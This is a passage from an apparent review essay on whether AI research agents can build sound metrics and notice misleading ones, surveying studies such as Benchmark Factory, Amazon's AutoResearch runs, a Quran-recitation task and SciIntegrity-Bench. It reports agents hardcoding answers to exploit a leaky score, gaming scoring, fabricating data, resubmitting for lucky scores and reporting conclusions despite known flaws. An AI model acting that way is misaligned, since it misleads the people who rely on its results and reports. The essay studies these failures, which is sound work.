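Zhou and colleagues then built EvalAgent, which gives the same coding agent written procedures for designing an evaluation, templates for plans and code, and a way to look up current software documentation. It wrote one or two metrics per agent and about 290 lines of code, and 65% of its evaluations worked on the first attempt. Three experts compared the two systems' work without knowing which was which and preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of cases.

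It is hard to say how much of this improvement reflects better judgement about measurement. When Zhou and colleagues removed only the documentation lookup, the share of evaluations that worked fell from 65% to 20%, so much of the improvement came from knowing how to call the software libraries correctly. The experts' preference is better evidence that EvalAgent's metrics were more relevant, but the experts compared it with the version of Claude Code that planned first, which was not the strongest alternative. Nobody checked whether EvalAgent's scores ranked better agents above worse ones, a check that Zhang and colleagues did run on their evaluators.

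Newer models have fewer problems with the software. Eight of the nine researchers in EvalResearchBench produced evaluators that ran to completion in October 2026, and the ninth failed because of its cost. But DeepSeek's questions included the answers, which is the same kind of shortcut as counting verbs in an itinerary. In both cases the agent chose something easy to grade.

### Checks that need no labels

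Zhang and colleagues could spot a bad evaluator because they had reference scores, which most teams lack for their own work. Engineers at Meta wanted to test coding agents on the company's private code, for which no benchmark existed. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such benchmarks and checks them without labels for individual tasks.

Each task is a code change that Meta's programmers have already made. A coding agent gets the description of the change and the code as it was before. A language model then compares the agent's version with the programmers' version and gives it a mark out of 100, and the agent passes if the mark is above a threshold. A separate agent builds the benchmark. It writes the database query that selects the changes, runs several models on them, and repairs the benchmark until it passes two checks:

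- Models of known strength come out in the expected order. People first sort the models into tiers by release date and public results. Each model must pass at least 5 percentage points more of the tasks than any model in a lower tier.
- Every model's pass rate is between 10% and 85%, so that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard to show differences.

Human reviewers also approve each benchmark. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lower-tier model, passed 68%. The building agent then changed the query to select larger code changes, and the two models passed 67% and 59%.

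The agent building the benchmark could fit it to the models that define the expected order. The system's rules reduce this risk. The agent must try changing the task selection before changing the pass threshold, and it can't change the grader or the expected order without evidence from outside the benchmark.

Shahidi and colleagues also tested finished benchmarks for five groups of developers on comparisons not used to build them. They set the expected results in advance. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% when set to reason at length and 54.4% when set to reason briefly. GPT-5.5 was the grader and may have favoured its own work in the first comparison, but the second compares two settings of the same Claude model. Both differences are larger than chance would easily produce.

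Shahidi and colleagues also tested how often random results would pass the checks. They treated the results of Opus 4.7 at four reasoning settings as four different models and shuffled them within each task to remove any real order. In 20,000 simulations per group, these fake models passed at most 0.22% of the time on the first try and at most 1.4% of the time within five tries. When the required gap was 3 points instead of 5, the five-try rate rose to between 3.3% and 4.9%. The simulation covers only repeated random draws, so it can't show how often an agent that makes targeted repairs would find an order that isn't there.

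They also broke the grader on purpose. The table shows the share of about 50 sampled tasks that four models passed under each grader.

| Grader | Strongest model | Two middle models | Weakest model | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working grader | 73% | 65%, 71% | 64% | See below |
| Compares the code with the wrong reference | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% | Both |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 96% | 94%, 96% | 90% | Pass rates |
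| Has no reference to compare with | 100% | 98%, 100% | 90% | Pass rates |
| Marks by length alone | 65% | 54%, 58% | 54% | Order |
| Passes any mark of 10 or more | 100% | 98%, 98% | 98% | Pass rates |

All five broken graders failed the original check, but so did the working grader, because two of the gaps between tiers were smaller than 5 points on this small sample. Before rescoring anything, Shahidi and colleagues therefore wrote a looser rule that also accepts a grader if it puts enough of the pairs in order by average mark. Only the working grader passes this rule.

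The grader that read only the agent's own account is the most worrying. It never looked at the code, yet its average marks put every pair of models from different tiers in the right order, probably because stronger models write more convincing reports as well as better code. This grader was rejected only because it passed nearly everything, and Shahidi and colleagues found that it would have been accepted with a threshold of exactly 94. Ranking models of known strength correctly is therefore fairly weak evidence that a grader measures what it should. Testing it on cases with a known answer gives more direct evidence. On 142 tasks, the working grader always passed the programmers' own code and never passed an empty change, a solution to a different task or meaningless padding.

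The building agent also misread a failed check. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. The check on pass rates caught the problem, but the agent concluded that Opus 4.5 was weak and lowered the threshold from 80 to 60. The system accepted the resulting benchmark, and the team later withdrew it. The agent now has to confirm that the models ran properly before it interprets a score.

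Finally, three engineers reviewed 30 of the tasks, one engineer per task, and judged 58 of the grader's verdicts. They called 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out a detail that the task description never mentioned. The engineers found this fault only because they read the tasks. The other two checks can't detect it if it lowers every model's pass rate by about the same amount.

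## Do agents notice when a metric is misleading?

In Meta's benchmark-building system, a model scored 0% because its name was invalid, but the building agent decided that the model was weak. To handle a misleading number well, an agent has to detect that the number is wrong, report the problem to whoever relies on it, and act on the problem, for example by discarding the result. Suppose an agent is training the news team's summariser, and the judge's score jumps because the model has begun to copy from the article. The agent may miss the copying, notice it but not report it, or describe it in its log and still submit that version because it has the highest score. The team gets the same useless model in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

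### Twelve weeks of book recommendations at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation system. The agents used AutoResearch, a method that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced. In this method, a language model edits the code that trains another model, runs it, and keeps the change if a score on held-out data improves.

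One part of the system sorts millions of books into a hierarchy. It represents each book by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar books, and then gives the book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code form a broad group, and books that share the first two codes form a narrower group within it. The agent's main metric was

weighted coherence = 0.5 L₁ + 0.3 L₂ + 0.2 L₃,

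where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarity between the embeddings of books in the same group at the first, second and third levels. The first level counts most because books share a first code more often than they share a longer sequence.

The agent found that it could raise this score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. With a million books and 10 codes per level, the third level has at most 1,000 groups of about 1,000 books each. With 1,000 codes per level, it has a billion possible groups, so most books could end up alone. Smaller groups contain more similar books, so the score rises, but a customer who browses a one-book group finds nothing else in it. If the score treats a lone book as perfectly similar to itself, the second and third levels alone can contribute 0.5, more than the 0.348 that engineers had reached by hand.

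The team responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of how usable the groups were. The team now wanted high coherence, groups that mostly held one genre, and a reasonable median group size. In 15 runs with over 150 experiments, the agent never met all three targets at once. Chandran and colleagues call this fault "metric fixation", in which an agent optimises a given metric without checking whether it still measures what people wanted. They conclude that the agent treats the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice".

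The only number reported for metric fixation, 0 out of 15, shows either that the targets conflict or that this agent couldn't reconcile them. It doesn't measure metric fixation. The better evidence is that people noticed the hierarchy was unusable, while the agent reportedly never questioned the score.

The agent also couldn't correct a metric it doubted. It could read the evaluator's output but not change its code, because an agent that can edit its own evaluator can inflate its score. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction was deliberate. The agent could still have written in its log that the groups had shrunk to single books. The study didn't test how it would have answered if asked whether the score still made sense, so we can't tell whether it missed the problem or saw it and considered it outside its job.

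The agent that worked on the other part of the system, which suggests books a customer may buy next, behaved differently. The purchase data covered only about 17% of the catalogue, and the engineers' version left out the rest. While testing something unrelated, the agent noticed the gap and wrote a method that used the missing books' text to place them. Its metric was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six suggestions, and Chandran and colleagues say that wider coverage trades off against this number. So the agent acted, without being asked, on a gap its metric ignored.

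It could do this only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data. Without them, Chandran and colleagues believe, it would have kept optimising on the 17% indefinitely. But information doesn't explain the whole difference. The team later reported secondary measures to the book-sorting agent and explained why they mattered, and it still didn't question the main one. One possible explanation is that filling a gap in the catalogue was more of the work the team had assigned, while questioning the score meant telling the team the assignment was wrong.

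### The same task with a loophole and without it

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) accidentally left a metric open to exploitation, saw two agents respond differently, and then closed the loophole. Their task came from a Telegram bot that checks people's recitation of the Quran. The agent started from a blank program and had to write one that reads an imperfect transcript, identifies the verses and splits the text between them, or rejects the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score adds up the errors in these three jobs, so lower is better, and the blank program scores 2.0.

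Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.5) had three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score used the same 258 recordings that the agents could see. When a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the correct verses.

Both agents wrote similar general programs at first. Claude then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, refused to write special rules for single recordings, and called the remaining errors "structurally unwinnable". Codex ran up to 30 experiments and wrote special cases for the remaining errors. One of its programs had a rule that matched one garbled transcript to its verse.

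For the second round, Askarbekuly and colleagues hid 107 of the recordings, stopped printing the correct answers, told both agents that a hidden set existed, and isolated the runs from one another.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **With the loophole** | | |
| Verse numbers written into each program | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
| Average score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| **Without the loophole** | | |
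| Verse numbers written into each program | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average score, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Average score, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, ignoring errors in rejecting recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Claude's refusals show that it recognised special cases as a bad idea and avoided them, even though this gave it a worse score. The paper doesn't mention Claude warning the developers that their metric rewarded memorising. Codex's behaviour is harder to interpret because the instructions didn't forbid memorising, and the finished code doesn't show whether Codex knew that the special cases would be worthless on new recitations.

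The second round doesn't settle this either. Askarbekuly and colleagues note that they made four changes at once and that two of them made memorising useless, so even an agent that didn't care about the metric's purpose would have stopped memorising. An agent that was willing to exploit a loophole also didn't necessarily do poor research. Codex's general program did slightly better than Claude's on hidden recitations, and its total was worse because one run failed to reject one of the two hidden recordings that weren't recitations. Three runs per agent on one task don't establish a lasting difference between the two products.

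Both agents did catch a fault in the data. Without being prompted, each flagged the same recording as probably mislabelled, declined to fit it, and listed it among the errors it couldn't fix. A human review confirmed that the label was wrong. The developers benefited only because they read these lists.

### Scores that look too good, and failures that look normal

Some misleading scores should be easy to catch because they are implausibly good. In the chatbot competition, an agent's faulty code returned a perfect log-loss of 0.0. Log-loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A model that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. A score of 0 requires complete certainty and no mistakes, which isn't realistic when predicting people's preferences.

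The agent could have found the bug by scoring a deliberately poor model, which would also have got 0.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues show that a comment in its code instead stated that the labels were "0, 1, 2", the assumption it needed to check.

In a run of the system that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built themselves, an agent did investigate a disappointing score. On a task about predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, an added training objective made the validation score worse. The agent read the logs, saw that training had used 15 minutes of the nine hours available, and concluded that the model was undertrained. It trained a larger model for longer, and the score improved enough for a bronze medal. The agent in the chatbot competition, by contrast, accepted a flattering score. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but agents whose job is to raise a score can be expected to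 question bad scores more than good ones.

Other failures produce no suspicious number. Mehta calls a software bug a silent semantic failure when an agent submits a patch in all five attempts and every patch fails the project's tests. Such bugs accounted for 80% of Llama 4 Maverick's failed runs, 68% of GPT-5's, 40% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In one case, the right fix was to remove an unwanted conversion of the user's data. Claude and GPT-5 both interpreted the task as keeping the conversion and warning users about it, and neither solved the bug in any run. Rerunning the agent doesn't expose an error like this, because the agent misreads the task the same way each time.

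Mehta tried two instructions that might have helped agents catch these errors. The first told the agent to explain its understanding of the bug before editing any code, and the share of runs that fixed the bug hardly changed (44% to 46% for GPT-5, 65% both times for Claude). The second told GPT-5 to write a test that fails because of the bug and then fix the code, which amounts to building a small metric of its own. Its success rate stayed at 44%, although silent failures fell from 19 to 16 of the 50 bugs. Mehta found that the extra work hurt performance on complex projects. Another likely reason the success rate didn't improve is circular validation, in which an agent that has misread the bug report writes a test for the wrong behaviour, so the test can't show that its patch is wrong.

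### Experiments with planted faults

Cases like these can't show how often agents miss a problem, because nobody knows how many problems there were. Researchers can measure this if they plant the problems themselves. Mehta fixed bugs in advance and then gave agents the original bug reports, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5 edited the correct code in 60% of its runs, and the other three models did so more often, in up to 90% of theirs. The experiment used only 10 bugs, with five runs per model on each.

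Agents do better when someone asks them to look for faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and in the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Metrics also often mislead by leaving something out. Amazon's coherence score, for example, didn't measure whether anyone could browse the groups. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flags almost everything could score well.

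*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses real defects instead of planted ones. Models audited ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark for scientific agents, and the paper reports how many of 12 confirmed defects each model found. Some of the defects were mismatched metrics that silently corrupted the scores. But the 12 defects came from these audits, so the count leaves out any defect that every model missed.

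When nobody mentions faults, agents often miss the ones that look normal. *AgentCheck* (2026) planted faults in the responses that five agents got from their tools. All five did worst on responses that were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The strongest agent handled 29 of these 40 cases and the weakest 13. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave a planted figure from the 2011 census, while two noticed the year and found the latest number.

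An agent can notice a problem only if its information reveals it. *SARC-DQ* (2026) gives the example of a 120-day-old price, which looks like any other price unless the agent has a separate record of its date. The statistics likewise let the Amazon agent find the missing books.

Detection may also get worse during long tasks. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) had models released in 2025 work through research projects based on neuroscience papers, where some of the results they received were plausible but false. Cui counted a false result as spotted if the agent immediately repeated the study instead of moving to a new question or drawing a conclusion. When Cui showed models the same false results on their own and asked whether they were valid, many were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During the projects, the share they spotted could fall below half.

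The two figures aren't directly comparable, though. An agent that doubted a result but moved on would count as having missed it, so the lower figure may partly measure willingness to act on doubts. A plausible false result may also contain no sign that it is false.

Some experiments separate noticing a problem from acting on it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 14 agents on finding bugs by using software. On average, they reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs, identified the wrong behaviour in 50.0%, and fixed it without breaking nearby features in 40.8%. So when agents identified the wrong behaviour, they fixed it successfully about four times out of five.

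Agents often notice a fault but don't act on it when it threatens the result they are supposed to deliver. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), agents wrote down a fatal flaw in their own work and still reported the conclusion in 82.5% of the analyses. Unlike a software agent whose task is to find bugs, a research agent that takes a flaw seriously may have nothing to submit.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. The only correct response was to admit that the task could not be done. Human annotators found misconduct in 15.6% of the 231 runs and unreliable work of some kind in 34.2%.

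Some models noticed signs of misleading data but carried on. In one task, measurements of flame speed jumped from about 19.5 to 32.5 centimetres per second at a point where the speed should have kept falling. A Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot remarked on the jump, fitted a curve to the clean part of the data, and presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion, without considering that it might be a measurement error.

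No model failed the tasks about tuning on test data or reporting only flattering metrics. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned these rules well. But agents in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' audit used test answers when they were trying to raise a score, so the models' success on these tasks may not carry over to long optimisation runs.

Yang and colleagues also removed the wording that pressed the agent to finish the task. The rate at which models made up data without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. They made up data just as often, but disclosed it more.

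Other studies find that agents do not reliably report faults they know about. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes tests in which researchers planted wrong labels in the training data of automated research systems. One system, Agent Laboratory, responded in one run by creating a synthetic dataset and in another by evaluating its model on only part of the data. It disclosed neither change in the papers it wrote. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their working notes showed that they understood what they were doing, but they reported it only in passing or not at all.

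Agents sometimes disclose an exploit and use it anyway. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a research agent that improves itself, describes four incidents in which agents gamed the scoring. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before the operator spotted it in the scores. One agent had written in its notebook that it intended to use the loophole, and others had listed theirs under "review risk" in their final message. Several agents also reported faults in the operator's software, including a checking program that crashed because someone had left placeholders unfilled.

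## Does this gap explain why agents do worse on open-ended research?

In one 2026 study of AI research, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found training methods that beat the proposals of experienced researchers. In another, agents running the same model wrote two papers, and experts rejected both. People supplied the measures of success in the first study, while the agents in the second had to decide what would count as evidence. If that difference caused the results, agents' weakness at deciding what counts as evidence is a major obstacle to automating open-ended research, where they are given a question but no number for judging progress. But the two studies differ in several other ways.

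### Who supplied the measures in Anthropic's study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and going along with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and got a score from a separate evaluator.

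People made nearly all the measurement decisions. They chose three to five benchmarks for each misbehaviour and read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the misbehaviour. They paired each misbehaviour with a model that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, which left room to improve. They also hid one more benchmark from the agents.

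The scoring rule was theirs too. For each benchmark, it computes the share of the distance to a perfect score that training closed,

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. An agent therefore can't do well by neglecting one benchmark.

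These choices mattered because the gains did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark. With the full sets, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten misbehaviours. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

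The human-made measures also had a weakness. A check on general abilities rejected any method that clearly damaged them, but it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although each one lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance.

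The agents did understand some of the measurement problems. Monitors caught rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent, which described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", knew that the score was noisy and used the noise to raise it.

### When passing the tests isn't enough

Part of the difference between graded and open-ended work may come from graders that miss much of what people want. In the August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' own programmers in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, and none was ready to add to the project.

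Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers spent on an average task. These estimates are rough, and METR's staff made them without the projects' maintainers.

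The projects' existing code showed what their maintainers expected, so the agent did not have to invent a standard. Most of the shortfall was ordinary work the agent left undone, and giving it a better metric might or might not have prevented that. The missing tests are more closely related to the skill of building metrics, because tests measure whether code works.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations behind the agents of 2026. METR thought that agents might improve on these softer goals about as fast as on the core code, but remain worse at them. Agents have since completed larger software projects, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own. That is a different standard from satisfying the maintainers of a mature project, so it doesn't show that the gap METR found has closed.

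### Two research questions without a metric

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects, using the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, a separate budget for GPUs, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

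One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into traits, such as formality or cheerfulness, and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data, before anyone has the correct answers. The second question requires a proxy metric, because the alarm has to stand in for an accuracy that nobody can observe.

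The personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows the main complaints about substance next to what the agent's own AI reviewer wrote about the final draft.

| Paper | Complaint from the original authors | Concerns | The agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | The measure of each trait is weak and may be circular | Measure | Asked how a fixed word list could tell verbosity from topic |
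| Personality | The five traits look hand-picked | Test cases | Called them the friendliest possible case |
| Personality | The new method does no better than an existing one | Idea | Found no clear positive claim |
| Alarm | A few failed attempts don't show that no such alarm can work | Evidence | Said the same about the six statistics the agent had tried |
| Alarm | The agent rebuilt a rival method whose code was public | Baseline | Noted that beating a rebuilt version is weaker than beating the released code |
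| Alarm | No original contribution | Idea | Said the result largely confirmed what people already believed |

The measure was circular because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then scored the model by the share of its words that appeared on a list for that trait. A model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well whether or not its personality had changed. The agent used language models as judges, which could have caught this, but only to support some of its runs. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, to show how much any training changes the weights.

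The alarm had a similar problem. Its AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is guessing), and the agent did not compare it with the leading alternatives on real changes. The agent had built a proxy and tested it mostly on cases unlike the ones it was meant for.

These complaints support the idea that agents measure poorly when nobody supplies the metric. But the agents also checked some of their work carefully. The personality agent gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim. When a second experiment seemed to reverse the alarm agent's findings, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had misrepresented results to make them more appealing.

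The last column of the table is the strongest evidence that the agents' problem isn't just a lack of knowledge. A copy of the model, given only the finished paper and a review form, raised nearly every fault that the experts raised. In the alarm project, ten rounds of review and revision each ended in a "weak reject". The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. But recognising a bad measure is easier than designing a better one, so the agents could still lack the ability to design one. The AI reviewers may also reject everything, which Kirgis and colleagues couldn't check because they had only two papers, both bad.

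### Open problems with written conditions

*Into the Unknown* has more tasks and gives agents the requirements for success. Its 15 tasks came from ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. They are follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers, and as far as the scientists knew, nobody had carried them out. Some have an obvious number to improve, such as how many measurements a method needs to reconstruct a function, but about half don't. In one of those, the agent has to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and work out which experiment would show this.

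No reference answers exist, so each scientist listed conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The benchmark's designers turned these into detailed questions and had GPT-6 Astra answer them from the agent's paper, code and logs. A submission counts as valid only if it is honest, includes everything required and meets all of the scientist's conditions. The agents could read the conditions before starting.

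Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none was valid. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check. Astra, the strongest agent, passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, and six of the nine agents never passed it. The all-or-nothing rule makes the results look worse than they are, since Astra met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions on 4 of its 15 papers. Astra was also the grader, so it could have favoured its own work.

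The scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The grader's judgments matched all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This is limited evidence that the grader is accurate, because a grader that found fault with everything would also have matched them.

Most of the honesty failures concerned reporting. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, and in 85 the numbers contradicted the agent's records. Faults in measurement were less common. In 23 submissions the agent used held-out data during development, and in 15 it misreported a baseline.

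The designers also read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two settings, but its launch program left out four runs at one setting. Fable then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch program instead of the plan. Because this validation was circular, the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and Fable kept relying on it in later reviews.

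Writing the conditions down was therefore not enough. After every attempt, agents in Anthropic's study got a score from an evaluator they did not control, while agents in *Into the Unknown* had to judge for themselves whether they had met a condition. Reliable feedback may explain more of the difference between the two studies than knowing what to measure does.

### Ideas, persistence and time

Weak ideas can't be the whole explanation. Both original research teams found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and in *Into the Unknown* the scientists supplied the direction. In Anthropic's study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran into trouble later, when their first hypotheses failed and they had no good replacements.

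Failure to change course is a better-supported explanation. The alarm agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that none could work. In 34 of the 64 logs in *Into the Unknown*, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and proceeded anyway. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 runs in which agents rarely revised their beliefs when the evidence went against them. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, neither agent restarted its project despite repeated negative reviews of its drafts.

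However, poor measurement can produce the same behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues say the agents rejected good hypotheses after tests that were too small. Suppose an agent tests three sound ideas once each, and each test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. About a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), all three tests will come out negative and the agent will abandon all three ideas. In its log, this would look like a lack of persistence.

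The alarm paper is a poor example of this, because its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that in his experience the rejected signals don't work. The agent's small tests had given the right answer, and its mistake was to conclude that nothing else would work either.

Anthropic's study supports the measurement explanation better. On two of the ten misbehaviours, agents switched from one family of training methods to another once the second scored higher. The same model that would not abandon a failing project changed direction when it had a trusted score to go by. But these agents also began each attempt in a fresh session with a short memory file, which may have made old plans easier to drop, and they were choosing between well-known methods.

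The evidence on time is mixed. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' main runs used less than half of the money budgeted for the agent's own thinking, and the personality agent stopped exploring after 5 of a planned 42 hours. But when they repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and still ran experiments that were too small. This kind of failure can therefore happen without underspending.

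*Into the Unknown* set no time limit and restarted agents up to five times. Across the papers that a single agent attempted, longer runs did no better or worse than shorter ones. This is weak evidence about whether extra time helps, because an agent probably spends longer on harder problems.

Long projects may also be hard for reasons unrelated to metrics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts under short time limits but lost under long ones. RE-Bench, a well-known test of this kind, scores the work automatically, so agents can fall behind on long tasks even when they have a metric.

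### Why these studies can't isolate measurement

The two studies that used Opus 4.8 held the agents to different standards. Anthropic's agents had to beat ideas that researchers had developed in at most a day, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to match papers that teams had worked on for months. The same agent could pass the first test and fail the second even if it measured its own work perfectly. The two groups of agents also differed in the length of their experiments, whether they could share results with other agents, and whether they had to write a full paper.

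No single study isolates the effect of the metric either, because none gave some agents a trusted metric and withheld it from others working on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to choose their hypotheses, experiments and measures, so any of these could have led to a rejection. They used only two questions, and their reviewers, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. *Into the Unknown* gave every agent the same written conditions. METR scored the same submissions in two ways, which tests the scoring method rather than the agent's ability to devise one.

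### If people keep supplying the metrics

The missing skill would matter less if agents didn't need it. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods at a scale people can't match, and people refine the results. This arrangement is economically attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour Anthropic paid its human researchers, and one set of benchmarks served roughly 150 attempts.

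AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of Kirgis's co-authors, explains why this arrangement would limit how much agents speed up research. It appeals to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If agents do a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

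1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If people spend 20% of a project building and checking the measure, and agents do everything else a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster. The essay was written by people who acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over rapid AI self-improvement, but this argument doesn't depend on that position. It does depend on the size of the human share, which shrinks if people can reuse one benchmark many times.

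But reuse has limits. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need new work as models improve and the questions become too easy. New kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark, so the team's agents have nothing to optimise. For these cases, they propose a system that automatically turns a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation, which would give part of the measurement work back to AI.

People may also be unable to supply a good measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, where agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A failed project could then appear to have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose misbehaviours that already had public benchmarks, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

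## How could an evaluation test agents that must supply their own metric?

Five evaluation designs could test this skill directly, either by comparing the agent's measure with something the agent can't see or by changing how much of the measuring the agent has to do.

| Design | What the test scores | Main cost | Easiest way to game it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed reference scores | How closely the agent's evaluator matches scores it hasn't seen | Reference scores for every model | Copying public scores into the evaluator | Run |
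| Three levels of help | The drop in hidden score when the tester withholds the validation split, then the metric | Hundreds of full runs | Recalling the field's usual metric | Proposed |
| Score prediction | Whether the hidden score falls in the agent's interval, and how narrow the interval is | One more question per run | Very wide intervals, or a weak model with a predictable score | Run in a similar form |
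| Planted defects | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | A sound twin for every broken metric | Raising an alarm every time, if there are no sound twins | Run on checking systems, not on research agents' metrics |
| Graded plans | Quality of the measurement plan | Expert time | A persuasive plan that the code doesn't follow | Run |

### Sealed reference scores

EvalResearchBench is a test of this kind. The best agents put about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the reference scores. Zhang and colleagues set budgets that total $320 per agent. The test was this cheap because the reference scores came from public leaderboards. Producing new scores would require running fourteen expensive benchmarks.

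Public reference scores also make cheating easy, since an agent that finds them online could write them into its evaluator. The rules therefore forbid an evaluator from looking up a model by name or reading the reference scores. An evaluator might still identify a model indirectly, for instance by asking which company trained it, so a person has to read the evaluator's questions. An evaluator gains nothing by giving every model the same score, because that does no better than guessing.

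A tester can also check whether a result rests on only a few questions. If the question weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the evaluator behaves roughly like one with

N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

equally weighted questions. Twenty equal weights give N = 20. Grok's twenty co-work questions, with their lopsided weights, give 6.8. This calculation needs no reference scores, so Grok could have done it before submitting.

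A harder problem is that the reference may be wrong, so a better evaluator can score lower. People could check a sample of the cases where the evaluator and the reference disagree, and report how often the evaluator was right. Testers could also construct a reference by taking one summariser and swapping names in 5%, 10% and 20% of its summaries. They would then know the true order of the three versions without a benchmark, but the test would cover only that kind of error.

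### One task, three levels of help

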